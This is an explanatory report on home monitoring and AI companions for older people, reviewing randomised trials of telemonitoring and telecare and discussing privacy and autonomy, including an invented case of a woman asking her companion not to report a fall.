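# Monitoring and autonomy in AI companions for older people, with the evidence from telecare

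## Home monitoring and AI companions for older people

Home monitoring for older people uses devices in an ordinary house or flat to detect a fall, an illness or a change in daily habits and alert someone who can help. The most familiar form is telecare, which uses alarms and sensors to call for help or report on daily activity. AI companions are newer. They are devices, dolls, robots, phone services or apps that hold conversations with their users over time. People may get one purely for company, but it can also act as a monitor, because a machine that converses aloud needs a microphone and may also have a camera and a record of earlier conversations. It can pick up signs of trouble that a motion sensor would miss and send them to a daughter, a nurse or a call centre. Whether it should do so when the older person would rather it didn't is a hard question.

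A person's care network is the relatives, friends, paid carers and clinicians who look after them. An alert is a message that a system sends when a reading or a remark crosses a set limit. If the older person does not answer, the system or a call handler may escalate the alert, which means passing it to someone else in the network.

### Why demand is growing

According to *Demographic trends* from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, people aged 65 and over made up 18.5% of the average member country's population in 2023 and will make up 26.4% by 2050. The share aged 80 and over, the group most likely to need daily help, will roughly double, from 4.9% to 9.6%. Korea is ageing fastest, and its share aged 80 and over will rise from 4.4% to 16.5%. Worldwide, people aged 65 and over made up 10.5% of the population in 2025 and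 are projected to make up 19.6% in 2060, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *By 2060, U.S. Population Will Be Younger Than Almost Half the World's Countries* (2026).

The supply of carers looks much flatter. The OECD's *Long-term care workers* counts paid nurses and personal carers outside hospitals, and finds 5 of them per 100 people aged 65 and over in 2023, the same as in 2013. National figures range from 13.0 in Norway to 0.2 in Greece. Because the older population is itself getting older, the same ratio means fewer workers for each person over 80. Combining the two sets of OECD figures gives about 19 workers per 100 people over 80 in 2023, and about 14 in 2050 if the ratio of 5 per 100 people over 65 holds. These estimates are rough, since the two averages cover slightly different sets of countries. Many of these workers are part-time, and in the European member countries the foreign-born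 share rose from 14% in 2014 to 21% in 2024.

Families provide most of the remaining care. About one in eight people aged 50 and over gives informal care, according to the OECD's *Ageing and long-term care*, but the number of younger relatives is falling relative to the need for care. For every 100 people aged 20 to 64, there were 22 aged 65 and over in 2000 and 33 in 2025, and the OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025) projects 52 by 2050. *Future long‑term care expenditure trajectories across OECD countries* projects that public spending on long-term care will almost double by 2050, to 2.8% of GDP.

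*The Lived Experience of Older Adults with Monitoring Technologies* cites a national survey in which 77% of older Americans preferred to remain in their own homes. The share of Americans over 65 who live alone fell from 29% in 1990 to 26% in 2023, according to a Pew Research Center analysis in *Fewer older Americans are living alone than in the past* (2025). So the pressure, at least in the United States, comes from the number of older people and the scarcity of help, not from a rise in living alone.

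### The kinds of monitoring

The pendant alarm is the simplest form of home monitoring. Telford and Wrekin Council's *Telecare*, a fact sheet from an English local authority, describes the usual kit as a hub that plugs in at home and a button worn round the neck or on the wrist. The pendant senses only the press of the button, which calls a centre staffed day and night. An operator there arranges for a relative, a carer or an ambulance crew to help. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Telecare National Action Plan* (2025) estimates that about 2 million people in the United Kingdom use telecare, and one large supplier alone handles 4 million calls a year.

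The great merit of a pendant alarm is that its wearer always decides whether to call for help, but someone who is unconscious or confused cannot press it. An automatic fall detector works without being pressed, but the person still has to wear it. *Patient and public involvement in the co-design and assessment of unobtrusive sensing* reports that one member of the public who advised the designers had watched a mother forget to put on her fall-detection necklace. The link to the call centre can also fail. British phone companies are replacing analogue landlines with digital ones, and most customers are due to be switched by the end of January 2027. The Department of Health and Social Care acknowledges serious incidents, including a small number of deaths, in which alarms did not work properly after the switch.

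*Navigating the future of artificial intelligence technologies* distinguishes active monitoring, which needs a deliberate act such as taking a memory test on a phone, from passive monitoring, which collects data without the person doing anything. Motion detectors, door contacts, electricity meters and pressure pads under a mattress or chair cushion each supply a small amount of data. Over some weeks, software combines this data into a pattern of normal days and then looks for departures from it. If the kitchen sensor nearly always fires before nine and one morning it has not fired by eleven, the system sends an alert. Somebody has to choose how long the system waits, because a short wait produces false alarms whenever the person sleeps late and a long one delays help after a fall.

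Some passive systems can detect more than a missed meal. *A Practical Case of Monitoring Older Adults Using mmWave Radar and UWB* lists six functions: following daily activities, detecting abnormal behaviour, screening for cognitive impairment, detecting falls, locating a person indoors and assessing sleep. Radar and other radio sensors can track position and movement without a camera, which makes them easier to accept in a bedroom or bathroom. Sensor data can also be used to guess at a person's state of mind. Studies in the review *Sensor-Based Technologies for the Detection of Unwanted Loneliness in Older Adults* linked fewer outings and less movement around the house to higher scores on loneliness questionnaires, though most of the studies followed few people for a short time.

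Passive alerts go to a wider range of people than pendant calls do. A suspected fall may go to the same round-the-clock centre as a pendant call, but a slower warning, such as that someone is getting up more at night or has stopped cooking, goes to whoever reads the charts. HousingCare's *Technology, Sensors and Pendant Alarms (Home alarm)* calls this lifestyle monitoring and describes it as early warning of deterioration that prompts a response from family or professionals. That can mean a son sees on an app at work that his parent had a restless night and has to decide whether to phone.

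Vital-sign monitoring (also called telehealth or telemonitoring) belongs more to medicine than to social care. The patient regularly measures blood pressure, weight, blood oxygen or glucose at home, or answers questions about symptoms, and the device sends the results to a clinic. Usually a nurse reads them, calls the patient if a number is out of range and asks a doctor to change the treatment if needed. This monitoring suits long-term conditions such as heart failure, where a gain of a kilo or two in a few days can mean that fluid is building up. The patient knowingly takes part each time, and the person who receives the results is trained to interpret them. But the clinic may not look at a Saturday reading until Monday, so this is a poor way to catch an emergency.

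AI systems that analyse speech are the newest kind of monitoring. The software can measure how a person talks (pace, pauses, pitch, a cough) and compare that with earlier recordings, or it can transcribe the speech and use a language model to interpret it, looking for things such as a mention of dizziness, a skipped meal or a wish to be dead. Researchers already collect such signals outside home-sensor systems. *Clinical Outcomes of Passive Sensors in Remote Monitoring*, a review of 26 studies, describes smartphones recording speech characteristics and swings in mood alongside walking and sleep. Who receives an alert from speech monitoring depends on how the maker or buyer configures the system. It may go to a relative's phone, a care coordinator or the company's staff, or the system may keep a note and alert nobody.

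### When the monitor is also a companion

ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) reports that the nearest thing many older Americans have to a caregiving robot, apart from a robot vacuum cleaner, is a speaker with an AI voice assistant. It also reports that some makers now sell tabletop machines for companionship. Combining companionship and monitoring in one device changes the problem in several ways.

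Unlike a door sensor, an AI companion collects what people tell it. Someone who chats with a device every evening may well mention a stumble, a second glass of sherry or a quarrel with her son about money, because the conversation is friendly and not because she wants it recorded. The more pleasant the companion is, the more it will collect. It also collects information from people who never agreed to this, such as visiting neighbours, grandchildren and care workers within range of the microphone.

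A companion that remembers last month's conversations could also use them to infer that its user sounds low, breathless or muddled. In *Advancing Responsible Innovation in Agentic AI*, Chandra and Navneet (2025) argue that a household AI must understand routines and even emotional states to give timely reminders and act unprompted, but that collecting the data for this erodes privacy in the home, where people most expect it. The inference can be wrong, too. A flat voice may mean depression, a head cold or a dull afternoon, and a relative who receives "possible low mood" on a phone can't easily tell which.

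Unlike a motion sensor, an AI companion can ask "Are you hurt?" or "Shall I call someone?" before it alerts anyone. These questions could prevent many false alarms while leaving the older person in charge, which is the strongest reason to think that a talking monitor might respect its user's choices better than a silent one. Asking only helps, though, if the answer is true and affects what the companion does. A companion also carries a risk that a pendant alarm does not, because a user who learns that the companion reports on her may stop talking to it. She would then lose its company, and it could no longer warn her family when something was wrong.

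### A fall, and a request

In an invented case, a woman of 84 who lives alone trips on a rug one evening and falls. After a minute she gets up, and nothing hurts. Her AI companion detects the thud and asks if she is all right. "I'm fine," she says. "Don't tell my daughter."

Older equipment would leave little to argue about. She would not press a pendant. Motion sensors might record a quiet minute in the living room, which is normal for an evening, and her blood pressure the next morning would probably look the same as usual. Only the companion has a record of both the event and her instruction about it.

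There are decent reasons to tell the daughter about the fall anyway. The CDC, the US public-health agency, says that more than one in four Americans aged 65 and over fall each year, and that one fall doubles the chance of another. Fewer than half of those who fall tell their doctor. Someone who knew about the fall could address causes such as loose rugs, sedatives and weak legs. A person who says "I'm fine" may still be hurt. In *There is more to life than risk avoidance*, an interview study of elderly people's experiences of falls, some older residents thought it important not to show pain after a fall, to reassure staff and relatives. A blow to the head is the most serious case, and the CDC advises any older person who falls and hits their head to see a doctor right away.

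Older people may not mention a fall because it did no lasting damage, as is the case with most falls. According to the CDC, one fall in ten causes an injury that restricts activity or needs medical attention, while the patient guide *Fall Prevention* puts serious injuries at one in five. They may also want to spare their children. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *I don't want to be a burden*, interviewed 19 older people in Changsha, China, and found that some hid minor falls from their children for that reason. "Sometimes when I fall, and it's not serious, I do not tell them," said a woman of 82. Others may fear having to move into a care home. People with mild dementia or cognitive impairment in *Attitudes of older people with mild dementia and mild cognitive impairment* worried that a fall would lead to this, and *Fall Prevention* links falls, even those without injury, to nursing-home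 placement.

Telling family can turn out well. A 75-year-old man in the Changsha interviews disliked the cane his daughter bought him after a bad fall, then got used to it and felt safer. But his experience does not show that the 84-year-old woman is wrong about her daughter. If she has capacity, meaning roughly that she can understand and weigh this decision and say what she wants, the companion must either not tell her family something that might protect her, or tell them something she asked it to keep private.

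### How to read a trial

How much weight protection deserves depends partly on whether monitoring protects anyone. The best evidence on that comes from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the monitor and who gets usual care. Without random assignment, a comparison can mislead badly. Families who buy sensors may be richer or more attentive than families who don't, or more worried because the parent's health is already declining. Random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly, so a later gap between the groups probably comes from the monitor. In good trials, researchers also count everyone in their assigned group, including people who unplugged the device in week two. This measures the effect of offering monitoring, which is what a health service controls.

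Participants in monitoring trials know which group they are in, because nobody can give a convincing dummy version of a nurse's phone call. This can bias their answers about how they feel. Hospital admissions are less prone to this bias, but they are hard to interpret. Extra admissions might mean that monitoring caught illness early, or that it sent people to hospital unnecessarily.

Many trials report a hazard ratio, which compares the rate of an event, such as a first hospital admission, between people with monitoring and people under usual care. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal, and 0.80 means that the monitored group's rate is 20% lower at any given moment. If 30 of 100 people under usual care enter hospital within a year, a steady hazard ratio of 0.80 implies about 25 of 100 with monitoring, which is 5 fewer people, not 20. The other 95 wear, charge or live with the device without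 that benefit.

A confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a result. If researchers ran the same trial many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. A hazard ratio of 0.80 with an interval from 0.65 to 0.98 points to a real benefit of uncertain size. With an interval from 0.60 to 1.07, the same ratio is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or slight harm. A trial with that second result was too small to tell which is true, so it doesn't prove that monitoring has no effect.

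To compare services that do very different things, economists usually use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. People rate states of health on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, and a year in a state rated 0.7 counts as 0.7 of a QALY. A service that raises someone from 0.70 to 0.72 for a year gains 0.02 of a QALY, equal to about a week of full health. If it costs £600 more than usual care, each QALY costs £30,000, which a health system can compare with its other uses for the money. The ratings generally come from questionnaires. A common one, the EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. It has no question about privacy or being overruled, so a user's resentment of a monitor lowers the QALYs measured only to the extent that it makes her anxious or depressed.

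## Randomised trials of vital-sign monitoring

If home monitoring saves lives, trials of vital-sign monitoring should show it, because the patients are ill and trained staff can treat the problems they find. Two of the best-known trials had opposite results. Nearly four times as many people died with monitoring as without it in a small American trial, while slightly more than half as many died with monitoring as without it in a much larger English one.

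### Extra deaths in a small trial

The American trial, Tele-ERA, took place at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota. *A randomized controlled trial of telemonitoring in older adults* (Takahashi, Hanson and colleagues, 2010) describes the plan to recruit about 200 patients aged 60 or over whose risk scores were in the clinic's top 10%. The trial enrolled 205, with an average age of 80. Half, chosen at random, received an Intel Health Guide, a home computer that records measurements and symptoms. They spent five to ten minutes a day on their readings and could talk to a nurse by phone or video. The others received usual care.

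Over the next year, 63.7% of the monitored group and 57.3% of the usual-care group went to an emergency department or stayed in hospital. The P-value was 0.35, which means that if monitoring made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about 35 of 100 such trials. More people died in the monitored group, about 15 of 102 (14.7%) compared with 4 of 103 (3.9%) under usual care, with a P-value of 0.008. The researchers could not find a cause for the difference in deaths.

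Chance is a more plausible explanation than the P-value suggests. The researchers designed Tele-ERA to measure hospital and emergency visits, not deaths, and they compared several other outcomes as well. A team that tests ten unrelated outcomes of a device that has no effect has about an 8% chance of finding at least one difference as extreme as this. The result is also fragile, since three more deaths under usual care would have raised the P-value above 0.05, the customary cut-off. By the counts, monitored patients were 3.8 times as likely to die, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.3 to 11. The trial was too small to show how much harm monitoring did, if it did any.

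Randomisation also balances small groups less well than large ones. According to Fox News' *telemonitoring not as effective in keeping older patients out of hospital*, the researchers thought the groups might have differed in unmeasured ways, such as support from carers or access to transport. Takahashi, Hanson and colleagues (2012), in *The impact of telemonitoring upon hospice referral in the community*, found that nine monitored patients entered hospice care, which is for people near the end of life, compared with four under usual care. The monitored group may have been sicker from the start, or frequent contact with nurses might equally have led to more referrals. A difference that small could also easily be due to chance.

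Monitoring may also have done harm. Harlan Krumholz, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, suggested in the Fox News report that doctors might overreact to small changes and treat problems that would have passed by themselves. Monitoring might also have falsely reassured patients. A breathless patient who believes a nurse is watching her numbers may wait for a call when she should go to hospital. If many people had waited like this, the monitored group should have made fewer hospital and emergency visits, but about six more people in that group than in the other made at least one. These totals don't rule out that some people went to hospital too late.

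*Effects of home telemonitoring on transitions between frailty states and death* (Upatising, Hanson and colleagues, 2013) found that seven monitored patients and one usual-care patient died in the second half of the year. That leaves about eight deaths among monitored patients and three among usual-care patients in the first half, so the excess was not just the result of problems at the start. There were too few deaths to conclude more from their timing.

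Other small trials of monitoring or extra care have had mixed results, some with fewer deaths and some with more. *Impact of telemonitoring home care patients* describes a trial of 58 people with heart failure or lung disease in which three monitored patients and eight others died. *The effectiveness of interventions on clinical and patient-reported outcomes in hospital-to-home transitions* summarises a Dutch trial of 306 heart patients aged 70 and over, in which mortality at 12 months was higher among those whose care was coordinated by nurses who also visited them. The excess deaths in Tele-ERA were most likely due to chance, perhaps along with differences between the groups. But nobody has shown this, and a service for frail people in their eighties shouldn't assume that monitoring is harmless.

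### Fewer deaths, and an odd control group

The English trial was part of the Whole System Demonstrator, a government-funded test of home monitoring in Cornwall, Kent and the London borough of Newham. *Effect of telehealth on use of secondary care and mortality* (Steventon, Bardsley and colleagues, 2012) reports on 3,230 people with diabetes, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways). Their average age was about 70. Researchers randomly chose which of the 179 general practices would offer monitoring. Depending on their illness, monitored patients measured their blood glucose, weight or blood oxygen up to five days a week and answered questions about symptoms. Nurses at a monitoring centre responded according to set protocols.

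Over 12 months, 42.9% of the monitored patients went into hospital, against 48.2% of the control group, the patients under usual care. The hazard ratio was 0.87, with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 0.98. The gap in deaths was wider, at 4.6% against 8.3%, or about 72 people against 131. With this many deaths, a few either way would change little. (The programme also ran a trial of alarms and sensors, where *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* reports no clear difference in admissions.)

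Compared with these figures, the four deaths under usual care in Tele-ERA seem low. Those patients were about ten years older than the English control group, and the clinic had chosen them because they were at high risk, yet they died at less than half the rate. The difference may be due to chance, but the English control group also had a problem.

Emergency admissions in the control group rose from 0.13 per person in the three months before the trial to 0.18 in the first three months of the trial. If the trial's first three months are excluded, the difference between the groups in the share of patients admitted to hospital is no longer statistically significant. The control group had no monitoring, so Steventon and colleagues looked for the cause of the rise in how the trial recruited patients. Staff who visited patients at home may have found untreated problems and sent control patients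 to hospital, while relying on monitoring for the others. Control patients, who would get the equipment only after a year, may have grown anxious and gone to emergency departments sooner. Recruiters often knew which practices had monitoring, so they may also have signed up sicker people for the control group, although the two groups' medical records looked similar.

Steventon, Grieve and Bardsley (2015), in *An Approach to Assess Generalizability in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, tested whether the control group's care resembled ordinary care. They matched each of 1,293 control patients with a similar person from the records of 88,830 eligible people who had not taken part in the trial, using 65 characteristics such as age, diagnoses, medicines and earlier hospital stays. The two groups should have fared about the same if the control group's care was ordinary, but the control patients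 averaged 0.54 emergency admissions over the year, against 0.41 for their matches, and 5.7% of them died, against 2.9%. Planned care, such as outpatient appointments, hardly differed, which suggests that the control patients sought emergency help more often rather than that their doctors changed their treatment. Some of the trial sites had advertised telehealth in the local media, which probably disappointed control patients who had to wait for it.

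When the researchers compared the monitored patients with a separate set of matched patients, the benefit disappeared. The monitored patients' rate of emergency admissions was 12% higher, with an interval from 5% lower to 31% higher, and 2.8% of them died, compared with 2.1% of their matches. This comparison was not randomised, and people who volunteer for a trial may be sicker than their records suggest. Steventon and colleagues thought such hidden differences were more likely to explain the deaths than the admissions, and disappointment at not receiving a device does seem unlikely to double a death rate.

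So the trial is much weaker evidence that monitoring saves lives than its size suggests. It still led to a national initiative to bring telehealth and similar approaches to 3 million people. The financial case was weak even on the original figures. Hospital care cost £188 less for each monitored patient, but that difference could be due to chance and leaves out the cost of the monitoring.

### After a stay in hospital

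Some later trials recruited people leaving hospital, when another admission is likely and there is more for monitoring to prevent. The French trial eCOBAHLT had more than twice as many patients as Tele-ERA, with the same average age. *Effectiveness of a home-based telesurveillance program in reducing hospital readmissions* (2023) describes the trial's 534 patients, who all had at least two chronic diseases. Half received home sensors and devices that tracked their vital signs, and geriatricians advised their family doctors. Within a year, 108 of the 267 monitored patients had an unplanned hospital stay because a chronic disease got worse, compared with 130 of the 267 under usual care.

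With monitoring, 40.4% of patients went into hospital, compared with 48.7% without it. This is a relative risk of 0.83, or a reduction of 17%. The published "relative risk", adjusted for age and sex, is 0.72, which would mean a reduction of 28%, but that figure matches an odds ratio. The odds are the number of patients who went into hospital divided by the number who didn't. They were 108 to 159 (0.68) with monitoring and 130 to 137 (0.95) without, and 0.68 divided by 0.95 is 0.72. An odds ratio is close to the relative risk when events are rare, but when almost half the patients go into hospital, it makes the effect look larger than it is.

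Even the smaller figure would be worth having, since it means one fewer person in hospital for every 12 monitored for a year. But the result was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04), and it covers only flare-ups of chronic disease, not other problems such as a broken hip. *Impact of a Home-Based Remote Patient Monitoring System on Hospitalizations* (Testa, 2025) also reports that monitoring in eCOBAHLT led to more emergency visits that ended without admission.

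Testa's study shows why random assignment matters. He compared 120 French patients, with an average age of 87, before and after they joined a round-the-clock monitoring service run by the company he works for. Hospital stays and emergency visits fell by 48%. But many patients joined just after leaving a hospital ward or emergency department, so their year before joining included at least one stay or visit, and some of the fall would have happened without the service.

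The least favourable recent result comes from UPMC, a hospital group and insurer in Pittsburgh. In *Remote Monitoring Approaches to Reduce Readmissions After Infection and Sepsis*, Yende, Talisa and colleagues (2026) followed 1,286 adults who had gone home after a serious lung infection or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Twice a week an app asked the monitored patients about symptoms and problems such as missed medicines, and worrying answers sent an alert to a nurse, so this was not strictly a trial of vital-sign monitoring. The trial compared a short list of questions with a longer one, and a team of ordinary nurses with a stronger team that included nurse practitioners, who can diagnose and treat.

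Across all ages, monitoring made no clear difference. The typical patient in every group spent all of the first 90 days at home, and 36% to 44% of patients in the monitored groups returned to hospital, compared with 38% under usual care. Among the 572 patients aged 65 and over, however, monitored patients returned more often. The figures were 38.6% for those monitored by the stronger team and 47.9% for those monitored by the ordinary nurses, compared with 29.7% under usual care. Younger patients returned less often with monitoring (about 36%) than under usual care (44.7%).

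The researchers had planned the comparison by age in advance, but it was one of about ten such comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would stand out by chance. The 182 older patients under usual care also returned much less often than younger ones, which is odd. If their low rate was due to chance, monitoring did less harm than the gap suggests. PulmCCM's *Remote monitoring to reduce readmissions for sepsis ... increased readmissions*, a commentary in a newsletter for lung and critical-care doctors, notes that about 10% of the older monitored patients died, against 6.6% under usual care, but the trial was too small to show whether that difference was real.

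The alerts could plausibly have caused the extra admissions. Patients completed 5,922 questionnaires, which set off 3,591 alerts, or about six for every ten questionnaires. Patients told interviewers that the follow-up was little more than advice to see their doctor or go to the emergency department. PulmCCM points out that few nurses would tell a frail person just out of hospital to wait and see based only on a phone call. Emergency department staff are also inclined to admit anyone whom a monitoring programme has sent in. Yende and colleagues also offer a more favourable explanation, that monitoring may have improved access to care that people needed.

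### Pooling the trials

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials, so a chance result in one trial has less effect. *Clinical outcomes of digital sensor alerting systems in remote monitoring* (2021) gave a pooled hazard ratio for hospital admission of 0.92, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.07, so it was still unclear whether monitoring reduced admissions. In *Effects of Remote Patient Monitoring on Health Care Utilization*, Smedslund, Østerås and Hestevik (2025) pooled trials from 2017 to 2024 across many chronic diseases. They found that the share of people who went into hospital was 14% lower with monitoring (interval 5% to 23%). If 40 of 100 patients would otherwise go into hospital, about 34 would with monitoring.

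The reviewers rated their certainty in this result as low, and they did not look at deaths. Many of the patients were much younger than those in Tele-ERA. One of the trials closest to an older population with mixed illnesses was a Norwegian study of 538 people with an average age of about 70, in which the monitored group had more admissions at 12 months.

The best evidence on survival comes from heart failure, where a change of medicine can reverse the fluid build-up that scales detect. Ferreira and Muller (2026), in *Remote Patient Monitoring in Heart Failure*, pooled 41 trials that counted deaths and found that the risk of death was 9% lower with monitoring (interval about 2% to 16% lower). They estimated that a service would have to monitor 104 patients for a year to prevent one death. *Digital Health Strategies in Heart Failure*, which pooled 16 trials, reports a larger reduction of 18%,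 or one death prevented for every 24 patients over about 13 months. The estimate from the larger set is more trustworthy because it depends less on which trials the reviewers included. However, it covers a mixture of services, including phone support from nurses and implanted pressure sensors.

*Remote Patient Monitoring for Patients with Chronic Diseases* (Suarthana, Oudanonh and Almeida, 2026), an evidence review for a Montreal hospital group, found no clear gain in survival and no sign of harm, with low to moderate certainty. It recommended a small pilot before any larger investment.

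A modest true effect would explain much of the disagreement between trials. Suppose that monitoring lowers the risk of death by 9%, and that about 10 of 100 frail patients would otherwise die within a year. In a trial the size of Tele-ERA, monitoring would prevent about one death. Chance could easily raise or lower the number of deaths by five or six, so a slightly useful service will often look harmful or highly effective in a small trial.

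### The nurse who responds

A vital-sign reading can prevent a hospital stay only if someone notices it, judges correctly that it matters and does something that helps. Most trials compare this whole process with usual care, so they can't show whether any effect came from the measurements or from the extra attention. Paul Takahashi, who led Tele-ERA, told Reuters Health (in a report published by Fox News) that "you have to have a plan for when you get information". Hall (2012), commenting on the trial, thought that its result might reflect badly on the way health care is organised rather than on the technology.

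A cleaner test gives all patients the extra care and randomly assigns some of them a monitor as well. Steventon and colleagues describe one such study, by Domingo and colleagues, of heart-failure patients who all had a specialist team and tools to motivate them. Patients in the study thought their quality of life had improved, and they spent less time in hospital than before. But those who also sent in their weight, blood pressure and heart rate did not do significantly better than those who didn't.

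The sepsis trial allows the opposite comparison, because it also randomly assigned the team supporting the app. Among older patients, 38.6% returned to hospital with the stronger team and 47.9% with the ordinary nurses, who could contact a patient's doctor but could not prescribe treatment. This suggests that the stronger team helped, but the difference could be due to chance. Among patients of all ages, the length of the questionnaire made little difference to results. The review *Telemonitoring in Heart Failure* finds a similar pattern across trials. Survival improved more often where specialist teams received frequent readings and had clear rules for responding, and little or not at all where staff rarely looked at the data or acted late.

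Nurses can do some of this monitoring by phone, without any device. *Protocol for a two-arm pragmatic stepped-wedge hybrid effectiveness-implementation trial* describes ENCOMPASS, a trial in North Carolina in which nurses supported sepsis survivors by phone for 90 days after they left hospital. According to PulmCCM, readmissions rose there too, but fewer of the readmitted patients died. The nurses may have caught illness in time, or they may have lowered the death rate among readmitted patients by sending in people with milder illness who would have survived anyway. Telling these explanations apart would require data on deaths among all the patients, readmitted or not.

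In some places, usual care already includes a good response. At UPMC, nurses or care managers tried to phone patients in the first week at home, and 79% of the usual-care patients insured by UPMC saw a family doctor within 30 days. Yende and colleagues think this left little for the app to add. A monitor might do more for patients who don't get such calls.

### From a clinic's monitor to a companion

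The trial of monitoring after sepsis is the closest of these to what an AI companion would do, because it relied on questions rather than instruments. Patients found the app easy to use, but some forgot to answer or disliked the standardised questions, and 40% of those assigned to monitoring never enrolled. A companion that asks about breathlessness in conversation might get more answers, but more answers would also mean more alerts, and in that trial the alerts may have led to older people returning to hospital.

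At least one trial has tested a talking robot in this role. In that New Zealand trial, one of those Smedslund and colleagues pooled, people with COPD had a robot called iRobi at home to help them manage the disease and prompt them to seek medical help if they got worse. With 60 patients over four months, the trial was far too small to show whether such a robot keeps people out of hospital.

The survival benefit in heart failure carries over to an AI companion only if the companion is part of a similar service. A companion connected to scales could send a patient's weight to a heart-failure nurse, and there is no obvious reason it would do this worse than a tablet. But if a companion detects that its user sounds tired and messages her son, a tired voice is not a measurement with a known meaning, and her son cannot change her medicines. He can visit or urge her to see a doctor, which may well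 help, but none of these trials tested that.

The trials also provide little evidence about people who don't want to be monitored. In England, 3,230 of the 15,171 people invited took part. The sepsis trial included only patients who consented and had no cognitive impairment. They answered set questions and knew that a clinic would read the replies. The 84-year-old who fell over her rug, by contrast, mentioned it to her companion in passing at home and asked it not to tell her daughter. To learn whether overriding such a request protects anyone, researchers would have to compare companions that pass the news on with companions that keep it private, and none of these trials did.

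## Controlled trials of home sensors and alarms

Home sensors and alarms are closer than vital-sign monitors to what an AI companion would do for the woman who fell over her rug. They respond to ordinary events at home, and their alerts usually go to a call centre, a care agency or a relative rather than a clinic. Researchers have found no clear effect of this equipment on whether people survive, stay out of hospital or remain in their own homes, though most of the studies were too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit. One trial also raised the possibility that monitoring can hasten a move into a care home, which some people who hide a fall fear.

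### Deaths and hospital stays

The largest trial was part of the Whole System Demonstrator, the English programme that also tested vital-sign monitoring. *Effect of telecare on use of health and social care services* covers 2,600 people, aged about 75 on average, from 217 general practices. Most needed social care, had trouble getting about, were likely to fall, or were confused and had a carer living with them or nearby. Researchers randomly chose which practices would offer telecare, and patients at the other practices continued with usual care for a year.

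Everyone in the telecare group was supposed to get a base unit, a pendant and whichever of 27 add-on devices local staff thought suitable, and they received about four add-ons each. Most had smoke detectors, heat sensors or similar devices, but only 23% had a fall detector, and 10% had security devices, the category that included movement and door sensors. Few of these homes, therefore, had motion sensors that could track someone's routine from room to room.

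Over 12 months, 46.8% of the telecare group and 49.2% of the usual-care group went into hospital. The odds ratio was 0.90 (95% interval 0.75 to 1.07), but the relative risk is a better guide when admissions are this common. It was only about 5% lower with telecare (interval 13% lower to 3% higher). The difference became just statistically significant when the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and earlier use of services, but not when they adjusted for a score that predicts emergency admissions, so this result is weak evidence that telecare reduces admissions.

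The trial is still fairly informative about admissions. The researchers had judged in advance that a change of 17.5% would matter, and even the best result within the interval is smaller than that. The trial is much less informative about survival. In the telecare group 8.7% died, compared with 8.9% under usual care, and the interval runs from 28% fewer deaths to 23% more. Over a year, that could mean anything from two or three fewer deaths to two more for every 100 people given telecare. Preventing two or three deaths would be a larger benefit than reviewers found for monitoring in heart failure.

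*Fall sensors, home emergency system, and social service* (Zoellick, Lech and colleagues, 2025) tested a system with more passive monitoring in Berlin. The study followed 180 people aged 75 and over who had eight motion sensors at home and a necklace that detected falls. Staff of a social service checked the sensor data every day and could phone if something looked odd. The study was not randomised, so the researchers compared these people with 708 others from the records of the same three health insurers, matched on factors including age, sex, care needs and earlier hospital stays.

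Over a year, the monitored people had 11% fewer emergency contacts than their matched controls (confidence interval 38% fewer to 28% more) and 23% more hospital stays (5% fewer to 60% more). Neither difference was statistically significant. Of the 4,111 people invited, 228 replied, and they may have had health worries that the insurers' records did not show.

The monitored group no longer had more hospital stays when the researchers counted only the 165 people who completed the year (ratio 0.98). But some of the people left out of that count had died, and people near death often go into hospital. Excluding them makes the monitored group look healthier, so the figures for everyone who started are more reliable.

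The system in the Berlin study produced 1,897 alarms in the year, but few were emergencies, which helps to explain why monitoring had so little effect on hospital use. Half were accidental, mostly set off by the automatic sensors rather than by someone pressing a button by mistake. Others were tests or technical messages. Only 22 alarms, about one in 86, were emergencies in which someone needed help, and 14 of those ended in hospital. Staff also recorded 14 alarms about unusual patterns in the sensor data, none of which led to anything.

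The monitored group had roughly 140 hospital stays, so only about one in ten began with an alarm. Even instant, perfect help after an alarm could not have changed the rest, which presumably began with a doctor's referral, a planned operation or an illness that developed slowly. The main hope for passive monitoring is that it might do better by detecting slow illness, but the daily checks of sensor data in Berlin did not achieve this.

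### Staying out of a care home

The usual reason for buying this equipment is to keep people in their own homes. In the Whole System Demonstrator, 3.1% of the telecare group and 3.2% of the usual-care group moved permanently into a care home within the year. There were fewer than 80 moves in all, and the odds ratio was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.57 to 1.59. Telecare could have done anything from preventing two moves in five to increasing the odds of a move by more than half. Most people in the trial were not close to needing a care home, so it was a poor test of whether telecare keeps people out of one.

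People with dementia are much more likely to move within a year or two, so researchers can learn more from a trial with them. *The effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of assistive technology and telecare for independent living* (Howard, Gathercole and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest such trial, ATTILA, which took place in 11 areas of England. Its 495 participants had an average age of 81 and had dementia or cognitive difficulties that suggested it. A health or social care worker assessed what equipment each person needed. Researchers then randomly assigned 248 people to a full package of any devices the assessment called for, such as medication reminders and monitored safety sensors. The other 247 could have only basic equipment: smoke and carbon monoxide detectors, a key safe and a pendant alarm.

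During the trial, 200 people moved permanently into care. Before adjustment, the hazard ratio for the full package compared with the basic one was 0.75 (interval 0.58 to 1.01). Some of this apparent benefit came from a chance imbalance between the groups. In the full-package group, 89 people scored in the two mildest bands on a scale of everyday abilities such as washing and dressing, compared with 74 in the basic group, and people with worse scores entered care much sooner. After adjusting for these scores, the researchers found a hazard ratio of 0.84 (interval 0.63 to 1.12).

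If 40 of 100 people with basic equipment would move into care over some period, then at a ratio of 0.84 about 35 would move with the full package. The interval runs from about 28 to 44. The adjustment may also have been too small. It covered everyday abilities, but the full-package group had also done better on a memory and thinking test, averaging 18.7 out of 30 against 16.9. If milder memory loss also delays a move, the true benefit of the equipment is probably smaller than the adjusted figure.

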